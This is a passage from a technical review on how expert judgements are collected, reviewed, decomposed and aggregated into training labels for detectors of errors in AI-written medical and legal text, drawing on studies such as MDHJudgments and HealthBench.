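If a developer doesn't state a policy on whether hard cases have right answers, each lawyer who labels the data will apply their own view. A labeller who agrees with Dworkin will almost never choose "no determinate answer", while one who agrees with Hart will choose it often. If three of the five lawyers on a panel agree with Hart, a detector trained on the panel's majority votes will learn to call many questions open, as much because of those lawyers' philosophy of law as because of the contracts they read.

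## Collecting expert judgements and having them reviewed

If three of five lawyers flag a paragraph in a long AI-written memo, the two who pass it may read the law differently, or they may have missed a wrong figure in the paragraph. Whether a developer can tell which happened depends on who labelled the text, how much of it they judged at once, what they could look up, whether they saw other people's comments, and who reviewed their disagreements.

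Cecil and Freedman (2026), in *Beyond Majority Vote*, tried several of these arrangements on the same material. They collected 541 chatbot answers to questions about cystic fibrosis and children's infectious diseases, including 140 for which they prompted the chatbot to insert a factual error. They divided the answers at line breaks into 4,377 sections. Reviewers first judged each answer as a whole and then section by section. GPT-5, prompted to act as a judge, also checked the sections that contained claims. When these judgements conflicted, new people, called adjudicators, reviewed the section. Some were medical experts and others were fact-checkers. The resulting data set is called MDHJudgments.

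### Who labels

Experts know things that other labellers would have to look up, and they notice when something is doubtful. In *A doctrine-grounded visual question answering dataset for Tactical Combat Casualty Care*, Kim, Chng and colleagues (2026) used AI models to label the treatments shown in videos of battlefield medicine, then asked two physicians and two medical students to rate the labels. On 88 items, each physician accepted 69% of the labels, while the students accepted 93% and 94%. The students accepted 23 of the 30 labels that at least one physician had questioned. The physicians more often called a label unclear than wrong, so much of the difference was in how readily people expressed doubt. With only two raters in each group, some of the difference may also be due to the individual raters rather than their expertise.

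Experts are expensive, though. Cecil and Freedman paid their expert adjudicators $130 an hour and advertised the fact-checking work at about $30 an hour. Expertise also doesn't guarantee careful reading. Among their first reviewers, medical professionals caught 12% of the errors in the reference built with expert adjudication, students in medical training caught 22% and AI researchers caught 37%. The groups saw different sections, so the comparison is rough. But the students and researchers had to find at least one source for each answer, while the professionals could rely on memory. An expert who skims a familiar-looking paragraph can miss an error that a layperson finds with a search engine.

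### What they label

The cheapest unit is the whole answer. Bologna, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *CQA-EVAL*, compared it with single sentences, using six physicians and 300 answers to patients' questions. Three physicians rated each answer. Their chance-corrected agreement on correctness was 0.74 for whole answers and 0.90 or 0.88 for sentences, depending on the scoring. For relevance the order was reversed, at 0.71 for whole answers and 0.32 or 0.29 for sentences. This makes sense, because a physician can compare one sentence with one medical fact, but whether the sentence is relevant depends on the text around it. (These figures use Randolph's kappa, which sets chance agreement at a fixed level however common each label is, so they aren't comparable with Cohen's kappa or Krippendorff's alpha.)

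Rating six sentences of an answer individually took nearly eight minutes, compared with four minutes for rating the answer as a whole. Bologna and colleagues found that rating only three sentences gave similar results in about half the time. Three sentences are enough for comparing chatbots but risky for training an error detector, because if one of the six sentences is wrong, a random sample of three has a 50% chance of missing it.

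Whole-answer labels can also hide errors that people find when they look closely. In MDHJudgments, the correlation between an answer's overall accuracy rating and its share of faulty sections was only −0.39. When an answer had one or two sections and every section contained an error, the most common overall rating was "fully accurate".

Cecil and Freedman chose sections as the unit to label, partly so that reviewers would not have to agree on where one claim ends and the next begins. But two people can label a section "error" for different reasons. One section said that people with cystic fibrosis typically need 200–300% of the standard calories, and also described some nutritional products wrongly. A fact-checker rejected the calorie figure, citing a children's hospital that puts the extra need of many teenagers at 30–50%. The medical expert thought that many children do need two to three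 times the usual intake, but accepted most of the other objections. Both labelled the section "error", so they count as agreeing in the data even though they disagreed about the calories. Labelling individual claims would have shown this disagreement, but it would have taken more work and led to arguments about what a claim is.

### What evidence they may consult

Cecil and Freedman told the medical experts to answer from what they already knew. This is quick and captures clinical judgement that may not be written down anywhere. The fact-checkers had to find a trusted source and copy out the sentences that best supported their decision, which lets someone else check the label later. The experts said they needed further research to judge 12% of cases, and the fact-checkers said the same for 35%.

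The evidence rule can change what counts as an error. One chatbot said that Rocky Mountain spotted fever, a tick-borne infection, can cause long-term fatigue and dizziness in teenagers. A fact-checker found no support for this and chose the option that treats the lack of evidence as a sign of fabrication. The medical expert saw no error, before or after reading a first reviewer's objection. A detector trained on labels like the fact-checker's learns to flag claims that are hard to source, which is close to what Obeso and colleagues' probes learned about names and dates.

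Developers sometimes want correct answers marked as failures. *OSReward* (Sun, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) collected judgements of AI agents that operate computers. Annotators had to mark a task as failed if the agent gave an answer without obtaining or verifying it on the computer, even if the answer was correct. This rule makes sense for training agents not to guess, but the resulting labels don't show whether an answer is true.

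### Whether they see other people's comments

Comments direct attention to details that are easy to miss. A chatbot listed Crohn's disease and ulcerative colitis as causes of greasy stools, and a medical expert at first found nothing wrong. GPT-5 then commented that ulcerative colitis, which is confined to the colon, typically doesn't cause them. The expert replied, "I was initially wrong", and explained that fat absorption happens much further up the gut.

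Comments can also persuade people of things that are false. Cecil and Freedman therefore asked experts for a judgement before showing them the comments and again afterwards. The experts reported an error in 65% of cases initially and in about 85% after seeing the comments. Eight of those 20 percentage points came from experts who had initially seen no error, and twelve from experts who had said they needed to do research. Nearly everyone who had wanted to do research ended up reporting an error.

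The wording of the second question makes this increase hard to interpret. Experts were told that previous reviewers had researched the excerpt, and had to judge it "assuming the comments are correct". They were not told which comments came from GPT-5. Only experts who had not yet reported an error saw the question, so it could add "error" judgements but not remove them. About a quarter of the experts' "error" judgements therefore depend on comments they may not have checked for accuracy. The true influence of the comments may be larger, because experts could change their initial answers after reading the comments.

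### Who reviews disagreements

The simplest and cheapest arrangement is to give one more person a casting vote, but that person's habits then strongly influence the labels, as in the French citation data. Discussion within a panel lets people combine what they have noticed. In *Grader variability and the importance of reference standards* (2017), three retinal specialists graded photographs for diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease, first separately and then by adjudicating their disagreements to reach a consensus. A majority vote on their separate grades missed 11.9% of the cases that the consensus classed as moderate or worse. Because the consensus was itself the standard, this figure shows how often adjudication changed the result, not how often the majority was wrong about the patient's eye.

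Disputed cases can also go back to the people who disagreed. In *Deep Learning vs. Human Graders for Classifying Severity Levels of Diabetic Retinopathy* (2018), two specialists graded each image independently and then regraded it if they differed. If they still differed after three rounds, a separate senior specialist decided. This takes longer, but it shows whether the original graders change their minds.

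Sun and colleagues used three annotators per item and treated unanimous verdicts as final. Two senior reviewers discussed the items on which annotators disagreed, and could discard an item instead of labelling it. The process, including a later check of the hardest items, took roughly 800 hours for 1,019 items. Reviewing only the disagreements saves a lot of work, but it assumes that unanimous labels are reliable, which they were not in MDHJudgments.

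### What the first reviewers missed

At least two first reviewers had judged 1,741 of the sections with claims. They disagreed on 402 of these. They agreed on the other 1,339, but in only 6 cases did they agree that there was an error. A developer who sent only the disagreements to adjudication would have accepted the remaining 1,333 as correct. Cecil and Freedman added sections on which GPT-5 disagreed with the people, and some in which they had tried to plant an error:

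| Why the section went to adjudication | Sections |
|---|---|
| First reviewers disagreed with one another | 402 |
| Only GPT-5 found an error | 389 |
| The researchers had prompted for an error, but nobody found one | 35 |
| First reviewers found an error, but GPT-5 did not | 8 |
| Total | 834 |

Medical experts found errors in 692 of the 834 sections, found none in 120 and split on the other 22. Fact-checkers found errors in 596, found none in 172 and split on 66. Recall is the share of the known errors that a reviewer or detector flags. An individual first reviewer's recall was 21% measured against the experts' decisions and 20% against the fact-checkers'. When first reviewers flagged something, they were usually right, 87% of the time by the experts' decisions and 75% by the fact-checkers'. Many of the missed errors mattered. In 35% of their initial judgements, the experts said the section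 contained incorrect information that would hinder the patient's actions or understanding.

### High agreement with an alpha near zero

Some sections went to two adjudicators of the same type, which makes it possible to measure agreement within each group:

| Group | Both "error" | Both "no error" | Split | Agreement | Alpha |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First reviewers | 313 | 10,859 | 2,045 | 85% | 0.15 |
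| Medical experts | 90 | 2 | 22 | 81% | 0.05 |
| Fact-checkers | 118 | 19 | 66 | 67% | 0.15 |

The medical experts' alpha is barely above zero despite 81% agreement because, as with kappa, one label dominates. The expected disagreement comes from shuffling all their labels at random:

"Error" labels: 2 × 90 + 22 = 202  
"No error" labels: 2 × 2 + 22 = 26  
Expected disagreement: 2 × 202 × 26 / (228 × 227) = 0.203  
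Observed disagreement: 22 / 114 = 0.193  
Alpha: 1 − 0.193 / 0.203 = 0.05

Because 89% of the labels were "error", two experts labelling at random at that rate would have agreed about 80% of the time. The low alpha mostly reflects disagreement over the rare label, "no error". When one expert chose it, the other did too only 15% of the time, hardly more than the 11% expected if the labels were shuffled.

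Experts who were not guessing could still produce an alpha of 0.05 (95% confidence interval −0.12 to 0.27) here, because Cecil and Freedman had selected sections that somebody suspected. Nearly all of those sections probably did contain errors, so the experts had few chances to show that they could recognise a sound one. Kim and colleagues, whose ratings were also lopsided, used Gwet's AC1, which assumes that chance agreement is low when one label dominates. For the 114 expert pairs, AC1 is about 0.76. The gap between 0.05 and 0.76 comes entirely from how each coefficient defines chance agreement, so a developer should publish the counts along with any coefficient. On these counts, two experts often agree that a suspected error is real, but a single expert's "no error" needs a second opinion.

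Experts and fact-checkers agreed on 73% of the sections. Where they disagreed, the experts were about twice as likely as the fact-checkers to have reported an error.

### One judge, two precisions

Precision is the share of a detector's flags that are errors according to the reference set. Cecil and Freedman scored the same GPT-5 output against three reference sets:

| Reference set | Sections | Precision | Recall |
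|---|---|---|---|
| Only sections on which all first reviewers agreed | 1,339 | 2% | 83% |
| Unanimous labels, plus decisions by medical experts | 1,730 | 90% | 71% |
| Unanimous labels, plus decisions by fact-checkers | 1,688 | 90% | 80% |

The unanimous set contained six errors, and GPT-5 flagged five of them. Its precision was 2%, so it must also have flagged roughly 200 to 330 sections that every first reviewer had passed, which made it useless by that reference. Adjudicators then reviewed the flagged sections and found errors in most of them. When the adjudicated labels replaced the first reviewers' verdicts, most of the false alarms became correct detections.

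A small calculation shows why agreement among reviewers made such a poor reference. Suppose two reviewers each notice 20% of errors, independently. Out of 100 errors, both notice 4, exactly one notices 32, and neither notices 64. A developer who keeps only unanimous labels has 4 of the errors labelled "error" and 64 labelled "correct". A perfect detector flags all 68, so its measured precision is 4/68, or about 6%. With a third such reviewer, it falls below 2%. Requiring unanimity works well when reviewers raise random false alarms, but it makes the labels worse when they mostly overlook errors.

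GPT-5 helped to choose the sections that the adjudicators saw, which favours it in this comparison. Errors that only GPT-5 found could enter the reference set, but errors that only another detector would have found stayed labelled "correct". Cecil and Freedman measured this effect by running GPT-5 nine more times without adjudicating the new flags. Median precision fell to 82% against the experts' reference and 81% against the fact-checkers', and recall fell to 67% and 74%. Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash, which had not contributed to the reference, had 83% and 81% precision and 59% and 65% recall against the same two references. GPT-5's advantage therefore explains only a small part of the difference between 2% and 90%.

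The comments are a more serious worry, because GPT-5 both flagged the suspected errors and argued that they were errors. If its comments swayed the adjudicators, its precision partly measures how persuasive it was. The fact-checkers' results suggest that persuasion isn't the full explanation, since they had to look for evidence and their judgements still gave a precision of 90%. However, they also saw the comments before searching.

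Nobody adjudicated sections that both GPT-5 and the first reviewers had passed, apart from the 35 with suspected planted errors. Any errors in those sections are still labelled as correct in the reference, so the first reviewers' true recall may be below 20%. The 2018 retinopathy study partly addressed this problem by having specialists review a random sample of 1,250 images on which the human grader and the algorithm had agreed, as well as the images on which they had differed.

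### Checking other people's labels

Cecil and Freedman then applied their method to *MedExpert*, a data set for which Yarmohammadi, DeLucia and colleagues (2026) had clinicians annotate 540 chatbot answers about prenatal care and young adults' mental health. According to *Same Verdict, Different Reasons* (2026), the clinicians also rated omissions by the harm they could cause, from mild to life-threatening.

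Cecil and Freedman selected for review 124 sections on which GPT-5 and the MedExpert labels disagreed. In 65 of them, only GPT-5 had reported an error, and new medical experts upheld 51 of these reports, or 78%. Some of the 51 were arguably outside MedExpert's scope, such as a claim about the use of stirrups during amniocentesis, a test that samples the fluid around a fetus. Others could have caused harm, such as a claim about how much bleeding is normal after the test. Cecil and Freedman defined errors more broadly than MedExpert did, so the 78% is not MedExpert's error rate.

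In the other 59 sections, the original clinicians had marked an error that GPT-5 did not report. The new experts found no error in 27 of them. Those 27 cases can't be the result of the original clinicians missing an error, because they had marked one. Either the two groups of experts disagreed, they applied different definitions, or one group made a mistake.

Labels can also be wrong without any expert making a mistake. Rafferty and Rajan (2025), in *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence*, audited MIMIC-CXR and CheXpert, two large public collections of chest X-rays. A program had produced the labels by searching radiologists' reports for names of conditions. Two other radiologists each checked 120 images per collection. They agreed with 52% and 59% of the labels in MIMIC-CXR, and 49% and 50% in CheXpert.

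The original report supported the new radiologists for 61 of the 71 MIMIC-CXR images where at least one of them rejected the label, and for 64 of the 70 such images in CheXpert. One image was labelled "pneumonia" although its report said there was nothing to suggest pneumonia. The program had found the word but missed the negation. A detector trained on such labels would learn the program's reading mistakes, even though the doctors who wrote the reports and those who checked the labels largely agreed.

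These percentages don't estimate how many labels in the full collections are wrong. Rafferty and Rajan took 20 images from each of six categories, so images labelled "no finding", on which agreement was high, made up a sixth of the sample. They made up 45% of the MIMIC-CXR images prepared for the other experiments. On a radiologist's advice, Rafferty and Rajan had also renamed the collections' "lung lesion" label "lung cancer". Agreement on that category was between 15% and 40%, and some of the rejected labels might have been acceptable under the old name.

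The two radiologists also disagreed with each other on 20% of the MIMIC-CXR images and 19% of the CheXpert images. Usually one accepted the labelled condition and the other saw nothing abnormal or could not make the condition out. Rafferty and Rajan attribute the disagreement partly to image quality and partly to real variation between readers. A yes-or-no response can't show whether the radiologist who saw nothing abnormal had overlooked a faint shadow or had noticed it and judged it harmless.

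### Overlooked errors and disagreements

Cecil and Freedman acknowledge the same gap in their own data, which do not separate slips, such as a wrong click or a lapse from fatigue, from true disagreement. Their procedure shows objections to new adjudicators but not to the first reviewers, so nobody knows how many reviewers who passed a faulty section would have defended that decision after seeing the objections.

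A split vote can reflect a real disagreement or an error that some reviewers overlooked, and a developer can find out which by going back to the reviewers. In the case of the AI-written memo, the developer would show the two lawyers who passed the paragraph the specific objection, but not how many colleagues had made it, and ask them to accept or reject it with a reason. The data set would keep the original label, the objection, the new label and the reason. If both lawyers reply that they had not noticed the wrong figure, the paragraph contains an error and the vote becomes 5–0. If they reply that the figure is right because the statute counts the period from a different date, the vote stays at 3–2 and the paragraph may be contested.

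## Measuring where the disagreement comes from

A developer can ask two lawyers why they passed a faulty paragraph, but can't ask about each of tens of thousands of labels. For a large data set, it helps to estimate how much of the variation in labels comes from the raters, the criterion they apply, the case they are judging, and chance. For example, retraining the raters wastes money if they disagree because the question left out the patient's age.

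In the 1960s, psychologists developed a method for measuring where disagreement comes from, called generalizability theory. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) applied a version of it to HealthBench, OpenAI's test of how well language models answer health questions. Part of HealthBench is physicians' judgements on whether an AI answer meets a written criterion.

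### A model of one label

Let a case be one AI answer paired with one criterion, such as whether the answer handles an emergency referral properly. A physician's label is 1 if the answer meets the criterion and 0 if it does not. A full model of the label that physician $p$ gives to case $c$ under criterion $k$ on occasion $t$ is

$$y_{pkct} = \mu + P_p + K_k + C_c + (PK)_{pk} + (PC)_{pc} + e_{pkct}$$

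where $\mu$ is the overall average. The other terms raise or lower the label:

| Term | Meaning |
|---|---|
| $P_p$ | How lenient the physician is in general |
| $K_k$ | How easy the criterion is to meet |
| $C_c$ | How well this answer meets the criterion, in the eyes of physicians generally |
| $(PK)_{pk}$ | This physician's own reading of the criterion |
| $(PC)_{pc}$ | This physician's lasting view of this particular case |
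| $e_{pkct}$ | Chance: whatever would change if the same physician graded the same case again |

This is a mixed model because it combines a fixed number, $\mu$, with terms that statisticians treat as random draws, for instance from all the physicians who might have graded the case. Fitting the model means estimating the variance of each term. If the terms are independent, their variances add up to the total variance of the labels. (Adding terms together is a simplification for yes-or-no labels, and a logistic version avoids it.)

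Two physicians grading the same case share $\mu$, $K_k$ and $C_c$, so they can disagree only through the other four terms. $K_k$ varies because some criteria are easier than others, and $C_c$ varies because some answers are better than others, so neither variation is disagreement.

At least two physicians must grade each case to separate $C_c$ from the terms below it, and some physicians must grade the same case twice to separate a lasting view from chance. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026) makes the same point about AI judges and runs each one three times for this reason.

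Repeating a single rater isn't enough, though. *How many prompts, models, and runs?* (Kishore, 2026) simulated three language models scoring 120 written requests by learners of English, using four wordings of the instructions and five runs of each combination of model and wording. Scores from repeated runs of any one combination were almost perfectly consistent, with an alpha between 0.91 and 0.94. But the expected correlation between two combinations was only 0.74, mainly because the models ranked the requests differently.

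### The HealthBench decomposition

In HealthBench, 186 physicians made 60,896 judgements on 29,511 cases, using 34 criteria. They judged the criterion met 77% of the time and split on 22.5% of the cases. Since 94.1% of cases had two graders, a split usually means one vote each way.

Borgohain and Mariathas fitted a model with terms for the physician and the criterion only:

| Source | Variance | Share |
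|---|---|---|
| Physician | 0.0043 | 2.4% |
| Criterion | 0.0286 | 15.8% |
| Left over | 0.1477 | 81.8% |

The physicians were about equally lenient on average. When Borgohain and Mariathas removed the votes of seven unusual graders, the rate of disagreement fell by only 0.06 percentage points. In *Two Emojis of Difference* (2026), three annotators rated emojis that language models had chosen to convey sentences. There, by contrast, the annotator's identity accounted for 29.1% of the random variation, and annotators' reactions to particular items accounted for another 22.9%.

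The 2.4% understates how much the choice of physician matters, because it covers only general leniency. A physician who is strict about referrals and relaxed about tone may have an average pass rate. Borgohain and Mariathas mention among their limitations that adding a physician-by-criterion term halved the criterion's share. If the lost half went to the new term, physicians' own readings of the criteria account for about 8% of the variance, more than three times as much as their leniency.

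### What the 81.8% contains

Borgohain and Mariathas interpret the leftover share as combining "pattern noise" (how individual physicians respond to particular cases) and "occasion noise" (variation within one physician from one occasion to the next). They take these terms from Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein's book *Noise*. In the full model, they correspond to $(PC)_{pc}$ and $e_{pkct}$.

But the fitted model has no $C_c$, so real differences between answers also count toward the leftover share. Suppose physicians never disagreed, every criterion had a pass rate of 77%, and some answers were better than others. The physician and criterion shares would be zero, and the leftover share would be 100%. The leftover share would also be 100% if physicians ignored the answers and tossed a coin weighted to land on "met" 77% of the time. We therefore can't tell from the 81.8% how much physicians disagree.

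A rough correction is possible using the published disagreement rate. For labels of 0 and 1, the variance among physicians grading the same case is half the rate at which pairs of them disagree. Borgohain and Mariathas put that rate at 0.220:

Total label variance: 0.181  
Variance from disagreement: 0.220 / 2 = 0.110  
Differences between cases: 0.181 − 0.110 = 0.071  
Part due to the criterion: 0.029  
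Part due to the answer itself: 0.071 − 0.029 = 0.042

About 28% of the leftover variance (0.042 out of 0.148) reflects differences between answers that physicians tend to agree on. The figure rises to about 38% if half of the criterion's share belongs to physicians' differing readings. On these estimates, pattern and occasion noise would make up between 51% and 58% of all label variance, not 81.8%. They are still the largest source, so Borgohain and Mariathas's main conclusion still holds, but less strongly. A model with a case term, fitted to the individual judgements, would give a better estimate than this arithmetic.

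### Agreement beyond chance

The published rates give an estimate of the physicians' chance-corrected agreement:

Observed disagreement: 0.225  
Expected by chance: 2 × 0.77 × 0.23 = 0.354  
Chance-corrected agreement: 1 − 0.225 / 0.354 = 0.36

This is approximate because 0.225 is the share of cases with any split, not the share of pairs that disagree. If one of five physicians dissents, the whole case counts as split even though six of the ten pairs agree. Using the pairwise rate of 0.220 gives 0.38 instead. The calculation also assumes that every physician and every criterion has the same pass rate.

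The assumption about criteria matters more. Two physicians will often agree just because some criteria are easy and others are hard, and such agreement is little evidence of whether they can recognise a good answer. Subtracting the criterion's variance lowers the disagreement expected by chance to 2 × (0.181 − 0.029) = 0.304. Agreement within a criterion is then about 1 − 0.220 / 0.304 = 0.28.

### Missing facts and medical uncertainty

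For 711 of the HealthBench prompts, physicians had separately agreed on what kind of uncertainty the prompt involved. Reducible uncertainty comes from missing context or ambiguous wording, which a further question could clear up. Irreducible uncertainty is genuine medical ambiguity. (Usage varies: *ClinAlign* (2026) calls uncertainty irreducible if it takes an examination or a test to resolve it, so a doctor could still settle the matter in person.) Borgohain and Mariathas compared the rates of disagreement:

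| Type of uncertainty | Cases | Split | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2,730 | 13.2% | 1 (baseline) |
| Irreducible only | 2,376 | 13.4% | 1.01 |
| Any reducible | 3,420 | 28.0% | 2.55 |

The odds of a split are the probability of a split divided by the probability of no split. They are 0.28 / 0.72 = 0.39 when information is missing and 0.132 / 0.868 = 0.15 when there is no uncertainty, so the odds ratio is about 2.55. Genuine medical uncertainty had no detectable effect on the odds of a split (95% confidence interval for the odds ratio, 0.82 to 1.25).

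The physicians were judging whether an answer met a criterion, not which treatment works, so their agreement doesn't show that they agree about contested medical questions. Two physicians with opposite views of a treatment can agree that the evidence is mixed and that the answer should say so. Consistent with this, disagreement was lowest, at 19.2%, in the group of cases about expressing uncertainty. The training labels for a detector that judges the medical claim itself might contain much more disagreement on the same questions.

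The effect of missing information also has more than one explanation. Disagreement was highest, at 30.0%, when physicians graded whether an answer sought more context. Answers to prompts with missing facts are probably graded on this more often, and physicians may differ over how many questions an AI system should ask before giving advice. Adding the patient's age to such a prompt might make the labels more consistent only because the prompt no longer tests whether the system asks for it.

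Borgohain and Mariathas stress that these tags explain only about 3% of the variation in whether a case splits, but this figure understates how useful the effect is. The explained share would still be about 3% even if every case in a group had exactly the same chance of splitting, because at such rates whether two particular physicians split is largely a matter of luck. The number of splits that could be avoided is more informative for a developer. If cases with missing information split 13.2% of the time instead of 28.0%, the tagged data would have about 506 fewer splits than its current 1,636, a reduction of 31%. That assumes the missing information causes the extra disagreement, which nobody has tested by adding the facts and having physicians grade the cases again.

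### Failed attempts to predict disagreement from text

If developers could predict from a case's text whether physicians would disagree on it, they could send the likely disagreements to larger panels. Borgohain and Mariathas tried several ways to make this prediction. A model using the lengths of the answer and criterion, the criterion's wording, and the number of graders reached an AUROC of 0.58. They also tried embeddings (lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning) of the prompt, answer and criterion together, which gave an AUROC of 0.485, slightly worse than guessing.

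Topic labels didn't help explain the disagreement either. None of the 300 comparisons between pairs of medical specialties showed a significant difference in disagreement. A classifier based on the average verdict on an answer reached 0.689, and most splits were on middling answers. This result is partly circular because the average verdict comes from the same votes as the splits.

The text may still contain clues to disagreement despite these failures. Borgohain and Mariathas used general-purpose embeddings with simple classifiers, which may miss the one ambiguous phrase that divides two physicians. A single pair of votes is also a poor measure of how contested a case is. Even the uncertainty tags, which separate groups with a twofold difference in disagreement, would reach an AUROC of only about 0.61. Prediction has worked better on more standardised tasks. Borgohain and Mariathas cite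 an AUROC of 0.78 for predicting disagreement over retinal photographs. For open-ended medical answers, a developer still has to collect several judgements to find the contested cases.

### Changes of mind and lasting views

No HealthBench physician graded the same case twice, so nobody knows how much of the disagreement is due to chance. Borgohain and Mariathas use a study of pathologists who reread breast biopsies to suggest that chance might account for 20–40% of the leftover variance. According to *Photon Absorption Remote Sensing Imaging of Breast Needle Core Biopsies*, those pathologists repeated their earlier diagnosis for 92% of invasive cancers but only 53% of benign cases with abnormal cells.

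The 53% can't apply to HealthBench as a whole. Under the model, physicians contradict themselves at most as often as they contradict each other, and different HealthBench physicians disagree only 22% of the time. Pathologists were much more consistent in *Training on PD-L1 scoring in non-small cell lung cancer*, where they scored 15 samples twice for a protein that guides lung cancer treatment and changed 4.1% of their verdicts at one cut-off and 8.6% at another. If HealthBench physicians changed their minds 8.6% of the time, chance would explain 0.086 / 0.220, or 39%, of their disagreement. This is only an illustration, because grading a chatbot's advice is a different task.

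*From Ground Truth to Measurement* (Chew, Eckman and colleagues, 2026) uses data that come closer to separating mistakes from lasting views. For each of 500 items, four annotators had judged whether one sentence follows from another and explained their labels. Two months later, they reviewed everyone's labels and explanations, including their own, without knowing who had written them.

Chew and colleagues found that the source of errors depended on how they defined an error. When they counted any departure from the consensus, items varied more than annotators, with standard deviations of 0.74 for items and 0.30 for annotators on the model's scale. When they counted only labels that were later rejected by the annotators who gave them, annotators varied more, with standard deviations of 1.19 for annotators and 0.05 for items. Labels on ambiguous items had nine times the odds of departing from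 the consensus but lower odds of being rejected by the annotators who gave them, so annotators who departed from the consensus on these items had often done so intentionally.

With only four annotators, the estimates of how much people differ are imprecise. Chew and colleagues warn that a stable disagreement doesn't prove that both readings are sound, since two annotators might share a bad rule of thumb. Their comparison still shows that a developer must choose a target before asking where the errors come from.

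### Matching the remedy to the cause

If raters split because facts are missing, the developer should supply the facts and collect new labels. In *Judgment Sieve*, Chen and Zhang (2023) tested this with crowd workers who rated how similar two words are and how toxic online comments are. Each worker gave a range of acceptable ratings instead of a single number. A wide range meant the worker was unsure, and ranges that did not overlap meant the workers disagreed. For the most ambiguous tenth of items, adding context, such as the comment being replied to, narrowed the ranges by 21.4% for word pairs and 25.7% for comments. Some narrowing was likely even without added context, because items picked for extreme scores tend to score less extremely the next time.

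Adding context to every item increased disagreement by 2.06% for word pairs and 3.54% for comments. People who lack the facts may accept a wide range of ratings, then form definite views once they learn the facts, and those views can conflict. Developers should therefore supply facts where raters are unsure, but not expect this to settle differences in standards.

Rewriting the criterion makes sense when raters understand the case but read the instructions differently. In *Evaluating AI-Generated Images of Cultural Artifacts with Community-Informed Rubrics* (2026), one criterion said that the body of a blind person's guide cane "must have sections that are a white color". One annotator took this to mean at least two white sections, but the designer had meant any white at all. Adding a few words to the criterion would fix this. In *Quantifying the Statistical Effect of Rubric Modifications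 on Human-Autorater Agreement*, Huynh, Shelby and colleagues (2026) found that adding representative examples and context to the instructions increased agreement between human and AI graders, while making the instructions more complex tended to reduce it.

Clearer instructions can also make raters agree on the wrong reading. Han and Kim (2026), in *Agreement Without Alignment*, had a language model rewrite the criteria on which five AI judges disagreed most. On a set of news summaries, agreement among the judges (alpha) rose from 0.577 to 0.646, but their agreement with human experts did not detectably change. The rewriting model had no access to the experts' labels, so it could choose a clear interpretation the experts had not intended. On HealthBench, rewriting 5 of the 34 criteria produced no detectable gain in either kind of agreement, though those criteria covered only 15% of the test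 cases. Physicians did not regrade with the new wording, which might have helped them more than it helped the AI judges. Han and Kim recommend using disagreement to find unclear criteria, and human labels or the original instructions to decide what the criteria should mean.

If the physician term, $P_p$, is large, the remedy is to train the raters or adjust for their leniency. If one lawyer flags 60% of a set of statements and another flags 40%, a model can estimate the difference and correct for it. The correction puts both lawyers on one scale but doesn't show whose threshold is right. Physicians in HealthBench differ little in general leniency, so training them to apply particular criteria in the same way would be more useful than adjusting for it.

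If raters have the same facts, understand the criterion and repeat their verdicts when asked again, any remaining disagreement is a reason to keep their conflicting verdicts in the data. *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026) attributes poor agreement among three psychiatrists to their differing clinical philosophies, but each psychiatrist rated each response only once, so chance may also have contributed.

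More raters give a better estimate of how a profession divides, whether the disagreement is lasting or due to chance. With $n$ physicians per case, the HealthBench variances give an expected correlation between the average verdicts of two separate panels of

$$\frac{0.071}{0.071 + 0.110/n}$$

This is about 0.56 for panels of two, 0.76 for panels of five and 0.87 for panels of ten. HealthBench's usual two graders are therefore enough to estimate the overall rate of disagreement, but not to estimate well how physicians would divide on any one case.

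## Turning several judgements into a training target

A detector usually learns from a single number per item, so even a developer with ten verdicts on a statement must decide how to combine them. Suppose an AI system states that a patient can safely take two drugs together. Two general practitioners, A and B, label the statement an error, and a clinical pharmacologist, C, labels it correct. Depending on how the developer combines the votes, they might mark the statement as an error, mark it as probably correct, give it an error score of two-thirds, or leave it out of the training data.

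### Majority vote and unanimity

Majority vote picks the label that most experts chose:

$$\hat{y} = \arg\max_k \sum_{m=1}^{M} \mathbb{1}[y_m = k]$$

Here $y_m$ is the label from expert $m$, $M$ is the number of experts, and the sum counts the votes for label $k$. The drug statement is labelled an error by two votes to one.

As Ibrahim, Traganitis and colleagues point out in *Learning From Crowdsourced Noisy Labels* (2024), this rule implicitly assumes that the annotators are equally reliable and make their mistakes independently. If that is true and five experts are each right 80% of the time, their majority is right 94% of the time. But if a misconception is so common that each expert is wrong more often than right, the majority is wrong even more often, and a larger panel does worse.

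Majority labels can also contradict one another when different people judge different items. *Dealing with Disagreements* (Mostafazadeh Davani, Díaz and Prabhakaran, 2021) describes two sentences that contain the same phrase but get opposite labels, because most of one group of annotators find the phrase offensive and most of another group do not. The same could happen when different doctors judge two AI answers that give identical advice about a drug. The detector would then have to learn from inconsistent labels, even if each doctor had been consistent.

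A stricter rule keeps only the items on which everyone agrees. Five independent experts who are each right 80% of the time agree on about a third of items, and their shared verdict is right on 99.9% of those. This advantage disappears when reviewers mostly overlook errors, as they did in Cecil and Freedman's data. The rule also removes every contested item from training, so the detector will later score contested statements without having been trained on any. A milder option, which Mostafazadeh Davani and colleagues attribute to earlier work, keeps the divided items but penalises mistakes on them less than mistakes on unanimous ones.

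### Soft labels

A soft label keeps the split of votes as a fraction. If three of five experts say "error", the label is 0.6. Developers usually train on such labels with the cross-entropy loss:

$$L = -[\,q \ln p + (1 - q)\ln(1 - p)\,]$$

where $q$ is the soft label and $p$ is the detector's score. Training adjusts the detector to make this loss small. With a hard label of 1, the loss keeps falling as $p$ approaches 1. With a label of 0.6, the loss is lowest (0.67) when $p$ is also 0.6, and it rises to 1.85 when $p$ is 0.99. The detector therefore learns to avoid near-certain scores on items that divided the experts.

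A developer gets the same result by entering each vote as a separate training example, with three copies of the statement labelled "error" and two labelled "correct". The copies don't record which expert cast each vote. *Jury Learning* (Gordon, Patel and colleagues, 2022) objects that a detector trained this way predicts how many people will disagree but not who they are or why. The label is 0.6 whether the two dissenters were the panel's only specialists or its only members in a hurry. If a user flags every statement that scores above 0.5, the detector's decisions again follow the majority.

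A single soft label is also imprecise. If three out of five experts call a statement an error, the share of the whole profession that would agree could be anywhere from about 15% to 95% (95% confidence interval). Training can average out this imprecision if the data contain many similar statements. But even a precise soft label measures opinion. If 60% of doctors think two drugs are dangerous together, the probability of danger isn't necessarily 60%.

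### The Dawid-Skene model

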